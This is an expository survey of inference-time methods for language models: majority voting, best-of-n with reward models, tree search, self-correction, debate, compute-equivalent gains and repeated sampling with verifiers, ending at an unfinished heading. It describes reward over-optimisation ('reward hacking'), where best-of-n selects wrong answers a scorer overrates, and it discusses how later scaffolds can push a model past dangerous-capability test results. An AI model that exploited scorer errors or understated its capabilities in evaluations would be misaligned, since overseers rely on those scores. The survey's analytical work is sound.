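Now suppose that the right answer still has 30% of attempts, but one tempting mistake has 40% and the rest scatter thinly. The table gives the chance of success for different numbers of independent attempts, with ties broken at random:

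| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | under 1% |

Ten attempts help a little, because the scattered answers get too few votes to win, leaving the right answer and one wrong answer, either of which can still lead in a small sample. After that, each attempt makes it more likely that the wrong answer is ahead. With 400 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly appear about 120 times, but the vote will almost never select it.

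Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, turn this into a general limit. As the number of attempts grows, the vote on each problem settles on the model's most common answer. Accuracy on a whole benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. Coverage has no such limit, since it keeps rising on every problem the model can solve at all.

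They measured the difference on existing records of 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The attempts came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model from 2024 that got about 27% of single attempts right. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 attempts and hardly changed afterwards, while coverage rose to 88%. So on more than 40% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote chose a different one. Only 20% of the problems had a right answer in more than half of the attempts, so most of the vote's success came from problems where the right answer was in the minority but still won because the wrong answers differed from one another.

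Voting improves accuracy less when the model is stronger. On GSM8K, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 77% with one attempt to 87%, and Llama 3 70B's from 93% to 97%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, both models solved about 100% of the problems at least once.

The paper's title describes the results on single problems better than the average result. On MATH-500 the curve levelled off but didn't fall, presumably because some problems where the right answer was narrowly ahead were still improving while others got worse. In practice, the attempts beyond the first few dozen were wasted.

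For the point at which a vote settles, Bay and Yearick offer the "effective number of answers". If the model gives answer *a* with probability *p(a)*, this number is

1 / Σ p(a)²

This measure is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 10 if it gives ten answers equally often. It was about 13 for the typical MATH-500 problem, and the suggested number of attempts is about the same or a small multiple of it.

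The rule underestimates the attempts needed when two answers are close. In the example with 40% and 30%, the effective number of answers is about 4, but it takes about 190 attempts before the wrong answer wins the vote 95% of the time. The number of attempts needed depends mainly on the gap between the two leading answers and grows with the inverse square of that gap, so a gap of 5 points would need roughly four times as many as a gap of 10. Someone running a vote can track the gap and stop once one answer is clearly ahead.

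### How much repeated attempts add to a benchmark estimate

Bay and Yearick describe a second ceiling, which applies to measuring a model's accuracy rather than choosing an answer. It concerns researchers who run the model many times on each problem to estimate more precisely how accurate it is on problems of that kind.

Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, because they share its difficulty. If *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, then *n* attempts at it are worth as much as

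n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing five members of one household reveals less about a city than interviewing five strangers.

If ρ = 0.1, ten attempts are equivalent to 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent observations. A hundred are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9.2, and a thousand to 1,000/100.9, or about 9.9. The equivalent number of independent observations can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

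Measured correlations are much higher than that. For two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics benchmark, Bay and Yearick found values between 0.41 and 0.61, so even 10,000 attempts at one problem were worth only about two independent observations. A researcher who wants a better estimate should add new problems. (If the aim is only to measure accuracy on one fixed list of problems, all of which the model attempts, differences in difficulty add no error and the formula doesn't apply.)

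This correlation comes from differences between problems, so it doesn't limit voting on a single problem. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts, the success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than expected by chance, leaving a correlation of about 0.0007. A vote can still pick the wrong answer when the attempts are fully independent, as in the table above.

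### Picking the highest score

A good scorer can overcome the limit on voting because it can pick out a right answer that appears only once. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of *n* attempts. For tasks with no single right answer, the scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses where people have marked the one they prefer.

A high score can mean a good answer or a mistake by the scorer, and searching for the highest score finds both. A scorer might work well except that one attempt in a thousand is a wrong answer that it rates above any right one. The chance of drawing such an attempt is about 1% with ten attempts, 63% with a thousand and over 99% with five thousand. The larger search is much more likely to select a wrong answer of this kind, even though the scorer hasn't changed. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

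In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their smaller model's accuracy rose until about 400 attempts per problem and then began to fall. They suspected the cause was wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the effect systematically, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller reward models were trained on its labels, and best-of-n then picked the answers they scored highest. As the number of attempts grew, the chosen answers first improved and then got worse by the gold standard, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising.

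*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a scorer's errors affect best-of-n. It measures the scorer by its mean squared error over the attempts that the model ordinarily writes. This average can be small even when the scorer is badly wrong about a few unusual attempts. Best-of-n can return any particular answer up to *n* times as often as the model writes it, so the mean squared error on the returned answers can be up to *n* times as large. With 100 attempts, the typical error (the root mean squared error) can be up to ten times what a test on the model's ordinary attempts would suggest.

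The best *n* is larger when good answers are rare, because a few attempts may not contain one, and smaller when the scorer is poor, because more attempts give its errors more weight. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* can do as well as any method, but only under a strict condition on how rare good answers are. They also prove that it can get worse once *n* passes a threshold.

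They also prove a limit for every method that relies on an imperfect scorer. Let *C* measure how rare the good answers are, so that *C* is 50 if they make up one attempt in 50. In the worst case, the returned answer falls short of a good one by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 50 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is about 0.18. It doubles if good answers are four times as rare. More compute can't remove the shortfall, because it doesn't supply the missing information about which answers are good.

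Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, limits how strongly the selection can favour answers that the model seldom writes. On GSM8K, as *n* grew, best-of-n first raised the accuracy of several models and then lowered it, whereas accuracy with the pessimistic method levelled off. This makes a poor choice of *n* less harmful, but the method didn't always reach a higher peak, and the user still has to decide how tight to make the limit.

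Training the scorer on more data also helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-weight reward model. For each scorer, they searched for the best number of attempts, up to 8,192 per prompt. The highest achievable gain grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. √(log *M*) rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The exact form is uncertain because growth with log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest scorers, but growth in proportion to *M* or even √*M* fitted far worse.

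Voting can also be combined with a scorer. Cobbe and colleagues let the highest-scoring solutions vote, and with 100 attempts, letting the top three to five vote worked best. This protects against a single wrong solution with an unusually high score.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested a more recent version in which each attempt's answer is weighted by a scorer. They used 441 hard geometry problems and a model with 7 billion weights, which they had trained further on geometry. Single attempts were right 24.2% of the time, and the weighted vote among 16 attempts was right on 38.0% of the problems. But at least one of the 16 attempts was right on 68.9% of the problems, so the vote achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. It did particularly badly when only one or two attempts were right, which is when a scorer is most needed.

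Even the right answers often rested on bad reasoning. Yue and Qu chose one attempt with the right number for each of 195 problems and had GPT-5.4 check whether the geometry supported it, without telling it which answers were right. It judged 12 derivations supported, 181 refuted and 2 uncertain. Yue and Qu selected these attempts specially for the check, so the proportions don't hold for all attempts. In 2022, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found sound reasoning behind nearly all right answers, though on much easier problems. Bad reasoning behind right answers is also a problem for scorers that learn from final answers alone, as those of Cobbe's team and of Yue and Qu did, because their training data label lucky guesses as good solutions.

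### Trying to make the attempts more varied

If a vote fails because too many attempts make the same mistake, making the attempts more varied might help. This would raise the level at which the vote settles if only one approach to the problem led to the mistake but several led to the right answer. Bay and Yearick recommend varying the temperature, the prompts or the model, but they haven't tested whether this raises the level.

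Varying the prompt helped little in early tests. Wang and colleagues compared ways of collecting votes from LaMDA, a Google model that scored 17.1% on GSM8K with a single greedy answer. Voting over 40 greedy answers, each from a prompt with the worked examples in a shuffled order, raised the score to 19.2%. Voting over 40 answers sampled from the same prompt raised it to 27.7%. Random sampling seems to have produced more useful variety than reordering the examples.

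Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried the idea with a much stronger model, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. The setting was AIMO 3, a competition in which programs have five hours to solve 50 olympiad-level problems on one graphics processor. The model attempted each problem eight times at temperature 1 and could run Python code. The program then chose an answer by vote, giving somewhat more weight to attempts in which the model had been more confident. If four attempts agreed, the program cancelled the rest to save time.

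With the same prompt for all eight attempts, the system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Nitarach then replaced some of the prompts with others that told the model to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. With three different mixtures of prompts, the system solved 40, 40 and 38 problems, also an average of 39.3.

The evidence is too weak to support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety makes performance worse. Runs with the unchanged prompt solved between 34 and 42 problems, and each mixture was run only once. A single run can be misleading. When told to write code first, the model solved 41 problems on the first run, then 38 and 34 on the next two. The results make a large gain from varied prompts unlikely, but there were too few runs to detect a small gain or loss. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with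 eight attempts, solved 31.0 problems on average.

The paper's explanation is also poorly supported. Nitarach argues that attempts at temperature 1 are already uncorrelated, so varying the prompts can't help, and cites 19 estimates of the correlation, all negative. But the formula used for these estimates gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem with *N* attempts, however many of them are right. It gives −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, so the estimates contain no information about the model. Bay and Yearick's comparison of separate sessions is better evidence that repeated attempts are independent, though it used a different and much smaller model.

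More attempts can also lower the score when time is limited. When the number of attempts rose from eight to 32, gpt-oss-20b went from solving 31.0 problems to solving 26. Nitarach attributes the drop to the shorter time left for each attempt.

Better selection could still have raised the score. The competition's hosts estimated that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b contain a right answer to about 45.5 of the 50 problems in the private set, about six more than the average vote solved. Part of that gap comes from having 20 attempts rather than eight.

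Variety can also come from how the software picks each token. A high temperature makes attempts more different but also lets in tokens that make no sense. The usual remedy, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a fixed total probability such as 90%. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's.

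One example is a sentence about the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light, cut off before the word "light". At temperature 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. In a story that could continue in many ways, the top word has a probability of only 11.9%, so the threshold drops to about 1.2% and many more words remain. The method therefore allows more variety when the top word's probability is lower.

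Nguyen and colleagues reported large gains from min-p at high temperatures. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K at temperature 1.5, min-p scored 18.4% and top-p 0.7%. But both did best at temperature 0.7, the lowest of the five tested, where top-p scored 36.1% and min-p 35.2%. Someone who wanted correct answers would have used that temperature, where the choice between the two made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that human readers preferred min-p's stories for both quality and diversity.

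Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the readers' scores, all for plain sampling at a given temperature. Only one of their 12 comparisons of min-p with the two other methods still favoured min-p after they corrected for the number of tests. When Nguyen's team ran a new study with human readers, min-p did better mainly in settings where all methods scored lower than elsewhere.

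Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K test on a much larger scale, with models from four families and 31 temperatures. When they compared the best result for each method from the same number of settings, min-p scored about the same as the others. In a second run with a different prompt format, min-p scored highest for 2 of 12 models.

Neither study tested whether min-p improves the result of a vote. Min-p might therefore help someone who needs many varied attempts from an open model, where users can still raise the temperature.

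## Search, self-correction and scaffolds, 2023

Voting and best-of-n choose an answer only after every attempt is finished. In 2023, many researchers tried to intervene earlier by using a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and determines what it works on next. A scaffold might give the model tools or a memory, prompt it to criticise its own draft, or lead it through a search. GPT-4 had just come out, and researchers hoped the right scaffold would get far more out of it than they could get from a single reply.

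AutoGPT, the best-known attempt, had GPT-4 split a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them in a memory and carry them out with internet access. It was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, but in practice it often lost track of its goal or repeated the same steps. Davidson and colleagues describe a more careful test of four agent designs from the same year. The agents could usually manage the easiest tasks, such as searching a file system for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

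### Searching through partial solutions

A narrower scaffold worked much better. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Solving it takes three operations, and the program runs through the same cycle for each:

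1. **Propose.** GPT-4 lists possible next operations. It might suggest 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. **Score.** GPT-4 rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", by trying a few combinations and judging whether the numbers are far too big or too small. The program asks for each rating three times.
3. **Keep.** The program keeps the five candidates with the best ratings. The set 10, 13 and 13 should drop out here, because no combination of them makes 24.
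4. **Expand.** Each surviving candidate becomes a starting point for the next cycle. From 4, 4 and 10, the operation 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and the last cycle finds 4 × 6 = 24.

These are the results on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote among 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains is right | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45% |
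| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates | 74% |

About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first operation. A chain that opens with 4 + 9 can't recover unless the model goes back, but the search can drop that opening before building on it.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the search visited about 70 partial solutions per game and called the model four times for each, so it probably used over 100 times the compute of a single chain. The vote among 100 chains therefore used about as much compute or somewhat less, and it did far worse. But voting is a weak baseline when single attempts are right only 4% of the time. Sampling 100 chains and checking the arithmetic with an ordinary program would have used about the same compute as the vote and solved 49% of the games, still 25 percentage points below tree search.

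The puzzle suits the method unusually well, though. It has only three steps, and a quick look at the remaining numbers often shows whether a partial solution is hopeless. An unfinished legal argument or computer program is much harder to rate. (A conventional program can also solve any of these games by trying the 7,680 or so ways of combining four numbers.) The result is good evidence that search helps when a model can recognise a bad partial solution, but little evidence of how often models can do so.

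### Drafts, feedback and reflections

Unlike tree search, which discards bad steps, self-correction tries to repair a finished answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write an answer, write feedback on it, and revise the answer using that feedback. The loop runs up to four times, and the prompt keeps all earlier drafts and feedback. In one example, the model wrote code that added up the numbers from 1 to n one by one. Its feedback was that this was slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, and the next draft used it.

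Self-Refine improved the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Several of these scores measured preference rather than correctness. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a conversation, for instance, its refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons and its first drafts won 25.4%, which counts as a gain of 49 points. Most of the improvement tended to come in the early rounds of refinement. When the task was to make code faster, three rounds raised the score from 22.0 to 28.8, and 5.0 of those 6.8 points came from the first round.

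On GSM8K word problems, self-correction raised scores by between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points, so the model could fix some of its mistakes but seldom noticed them.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory that carries over from one attempt to the next. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program puts the last few notes into the next prompt. One task in a simulated household was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The model took a mug but failed to find its way back to the lamp. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. With up to 12 rounds of notes, the model completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

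Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, from 80% to 91%. The model wrote up to six tests for its own code, ran them and revised the code if any failed. On a similar benchmark, MBPP, the same procedure lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The score fell because the agent stopped as soon as its code passed its own tests, and those tests were less reliable on MBPP. Of the programs that passed all of them, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

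Shinn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With written reflections but no tests it solved 52%, because it couldn't detect when its code was already right and kept editing it. With tests but no reflections it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. The drop and the gain are only four problems each, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the pattern in Self-Refine. The reflections helped once running the code had given the model new information.

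### Correction without outside information

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the reported progress had depended on such information. (This is not the Huang whose team analysed best-of-n.) They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. In one version, the program knew the right answer and ended the loop as soon as the model reached it. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change anything. The table gives accuracy after up to two rounds:

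| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised alone | Revised with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Oracle feedback makes the test much easier than it looks, because the model can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so allowing up to two different random guesses among the four remaining options whenever GPT-3.5 is wrong would fix half of its errors and raise its accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with self-correction. For GPT-4, random guessing would give 91.0%, above the 85.5% it achieved with self-correction.

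Without the oracle, revision can do harm as well as good. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *f* the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)·f − a·b

which is positive only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, where *a* is 0.955, revision would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. For a model that starts at 25%, a third of the rate would be enough. So the better the first answers are, the more discerning the reviewer has to be.

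GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it turned right into wrong more often than wrong into right. The prompt probably made this worse, because it told the model to find problems whether or not there were any. More neutral wording reduced the damage for GPT-4 Turbo, to as little as half a point on GSM8K, but no wording that Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain. (They gave all models except GPT-3.5 only 200 questions per benchmark, so half a point is a single question.)

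Huang and colleagues found another weakness in the Self-Refine results. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step looked for missing ones, and the share of words used rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang's team told the model at the start to include all the words, its first draft used 81.8% of them. Adding the revision loop lowered this to 75.1% and took seven times as many calls. The team accepts that self-correction may still help with matters such as style or safety, where a model can judge its own output better than it can judge its reasoning.

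### Self-correction in newer models

Revising their answers hurts models from 2025 less than it hurt earlier ones, but it doesn't help them much either. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, from mathematics to law. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer counted as correct only if it met them all. Over five turns, the models could revise their answer or stop. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%, while most of the others stayed level or got slightly worse. Law was a partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points.

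The models improved far more when they were told which requirements they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, though this overstates its ability because the feedback came from the same checklist used to score it. In a more informative test, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the list of criteria but not which ones its answer had failed, and it still reached 75.8%. Models given feedback on only half of the requirements fixed those and did little about the rest. Like ChatGPT in 2023, these models mostly failed to notice what was missing.

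Reasoning models also do much of their checking before they give a first answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how models respond to errors planted in their reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small model, openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K problems and 81.9% on harder competition problems. In another 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively, it gave the right answer without visibly correcting the error. This leaves less for a second review to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested a range of correction methods, some with outside tools, and found that they could help on complex reasoning but added little to reasoning models and took a lot of time.

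The errors that remain may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The proposed explanation is that strong models make deeper mistakes than weak ones. This is still a hypothesis, but it would add to the problem shown by the arithmetic above, since a strong model would have fewer wrong answers it could fix as well as more right answers to lose. Some mathematics systems built since 2025 check and revise their own work successfully, using much more elaborate procedures.

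### Debate against a plain vote

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. The idea is that one copy may catch mistakes that another misses. After a few rounds, a program takes a majority vote. Early reports compared debate with a single answer or with a vote among one answer per debater, but each debater generates several answers, so debate generated more answers than either baseline.

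Huang and colleagues compared debate between copies of a model with majority voting, using the same number of responses for each. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single response. Three copies scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion weights. Averaged over four sets of questions, single answers were right 80.4% of the time, three debaters over three rounds 84.4%, and a vote among nine samples 84.8%. Debate and voting produced about the same amount of text. But the debaters also read each other's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

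Debate among different models scored about a point lower than a vote among samples from those same models. Giving each debater its own persona also lowered accuracy, most of all when the personas were nearly alike. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest ones have almost no room to improve on these benchmarks, so it is less clear whether debate would help flagship models on much harder tasks. They also found that long debate transcripts had exceeded the models' input limit without any warning. Before they fixed this, debate had looked 1.8 points worse than voting instead of about equal, and other comparisons may contain the same error.

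Other recent results mostly agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains from debate to simple voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found only a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more rounds before the vote lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions, while more agents raised it.

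Debate can even do worse than asking a model once. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small model Ministral-3-8B solved 24.7% of a set of hard word problems alone and 20.7% after debating with copies of itself. When each copy revised its own answer without seeing the others, the score was 48.3%, with less than half as many tokens as debate. This large gain from unaided self-correction may not contradict Huang and colleagues, because a model that starts at 24.7% has few right answers to lose, so revision can raise its score even if it is unreliable.

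The clearest exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), on inferring product attributes missing from listings. With ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%. But elsewhere the paper gives 86.8% for debate between two agents over five rounds, which is also ten calls and would leave debate almost no lead over voting. For questions whose answers can be tallied, a plain vote is the better default. The debate results don't settle how well agents work when they divide up a long task and share their results.

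### Measuring gains in training compute

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how much such methods were worth overall. They covered more than inference-time methods and sorted what they call post-training enhancements into five kinds:

- **Tools**, such as a calculator or a search engine that a model learns to use.
- **Prompting**, such as solved examples or chain of thought.
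- **Scaffolding**, such as tree search and agents.
- **Solution choice**, which covers voting and best-of-n.
- **Data**, meaning further training on better material, such as a small model learning from a larger one's explanations.

Ideally, one would measure a method's compute-equivalent gain by training plain models with increasing compute until one matched the enhanced model. Davidson and colleagues had only published results to work with, so they usually looked for a smaller model with the method that beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

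One calculation uses the scorer that Cobbe's team built in 2021, which let a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters beat the largest one, with 175 billion, on GSM8K. OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. The largest model was about 26 times the size of the smaller one, so the scorer's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

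By this measure, most of the surveyed methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The methods typically required one-time compute of less than 1% of the amount used in the original training.

Davidson and colleagues give many of the reasons to treat these numbers with a lot of caution. They took each method's results from a single paper, usually written by the method's developers, who had a strong incentive to choose benchmarks where it did well. Any flaw in the original comparison carries over. For example, a gain computed from Self-Refine's word-inclusion task would mostly have measured how weak the first prompt was.

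The larger model in a comparison may also be worse than its training compute suggests. The estimate of over 9 for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different series of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. An eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. These benchmarks involved less mathematics, which accounts for part of the difference, but the estimate of over 9 clearly doesn't apply to chain of thought in general.

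Estimates of the gain from an agent can depend on guesses about training compute. LATS, a search agent running on GPT-3.5, beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, that gain is equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold, but OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model. The estimate also leaves out the agent's inference compute, which was about 80 times as much per task.

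Gains also vary widely by task. Toolformer, a model trained to use several tools, gained a factor of more than 20 on factual questions and nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. For one combination of cleaner training data and voting, fitting a curve to the scores gave a gain of a factor of 6 on GSM8K and 1,200,000 on a harder mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues call some of these fitted values implausibly high. A very large value can mean only that extra training compute barely improves that score.

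One also can't simply multiply the gains from different methods, because some may fix the same mistakes. Three methods that each gave a factor of 10 would give a factor of 1,000 together only if their effects were independent. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but had too little data to estimate them. Their survey supports the claim that cheap methods could considerably improve the models of 2023 on particular tasks. It doesn't give a multiplier for a model as a whole, especially not for a current model that already reasons at length by default.

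### A safety margin for later improvements

Davidson and colleagues drew a policy conclusion that needs less precision. Developers test a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, but users may later find a scaffold or prompt that makes it more capable. Developers should therefore test with the best methods available and treat the result as a lower bound. They should also leave a "safety buffer" by having protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a similar margin by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts.

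The argument assumes that people will keep finding useful methods and that these will help with the dangerous tasks, not only with school mathematics. It is strongest where the original test used weak prompts and few attempts. Evidence from 2026 shows that tests with low token budgets understate what models can do. A developer who has already tested a model with strong scaffolds and plenty of compute needs a smaller margin.

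The margin can also be smaller if the developer keeps control after release. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for risky uses and restrict access when someone finds a dangerous improvement. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because anyone can then add a scaffold on their own computers. Rules that apply only to large training runs would also miss most such improvements, because they cost so little to develop. The right size for the margin depends on how far several methods together can improve one model, which Davidson and colleagues left to future experiments.

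## Repeated sampling with a verifier, 2024

In 2024, several researchers let a model attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times and used a verifier to find an attempt that worked. This was simpler than building an elaborate scaffold. AlphaCode had done the same in 2022 with a model built for programming contests, but the newer experiments used general models that anyone could download or rent.

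### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts. (The title refers to the theorem that a monkey typing at random for long enough will produce any given text.) They used five sets of tasks:

- 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, where a program compares the final answer with the known one.
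- 128 harder problems from MATH, scored in the same way.
- 130 problems from MiniF2F-MATH, which the model has to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.
- Programming-contest problems from CodeContests, where the model's program has to pass hidden test cases.
- SWE-bench Lite, 300 real issues reported on GitHub, where the model edits a project's code and the project's own tests check the result.

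On the first four sets, Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, each attempt is a full agent run in which the model explores and edits the code, so Brown and colleagues limited DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to 250 attempts per issue.

Coverage rose steadily with more attempts on all five tasks. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Some very weak models also improved a lot. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. But the Pythia models, an open series, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included too little code.

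On MATH, making a hundred times as many attempts helped little without a verifier to identify the correct answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage for the smaller Llama model rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, or all but two of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues also tried to pick the right answer without the answer key, using a majority vote, a reward model's score, or a vote weighted by that score. Over the same range, the most any of these methods improved was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vote levels off at the model's most common answer, and a reward model makes its own mistakes.

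The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also depends on a verifier that a user wouldn't have. An issue counts as solved if any of the 250 edits passes the benchmark's tests, but a programmer fixing a new bug doesn't have tests for the fix yet. The 43% came from a system that had to submit a single edit. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code, so an edit could pass by chance, although leaving these issues out changed the results little. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the benchmark lists as correct.

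### Five cheap attempts or one expensive one

Repeated sampling can let a cheap model compete with an expensive one. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite at the prices of mid-2024, using the same scaffold for each:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

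Five attempts with the cheap model solved 29.6% of issues, more than one attempt with Claude, at about a fifth of the price. But this figure is again coverage, which counts an issue as solved if any of the five edits is correct. Picking one of the five at random would be right 15.9% of the time, and matching Claude would require a selection method that recovers nearly 80% of the difference between 15.9% and 29.6%.

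Brown (2025) built such a method for software issues in a later thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*. The model wrote its own tests, and a model chose among the candidate edits that passed the most. With ten candidates, this recovered just over half of the difference between a single attempt and full coverage. At that rate, the five DeepSeek attempts would have solved about 23% of the issues, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. They could still have been better value, depending on the cost of selection.

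Whether a smaller or larger model is better for repeated sampling depends on the task. With the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F problems in at least one attempt than the 70-billion-parameter model did, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

### How to estimate coverage

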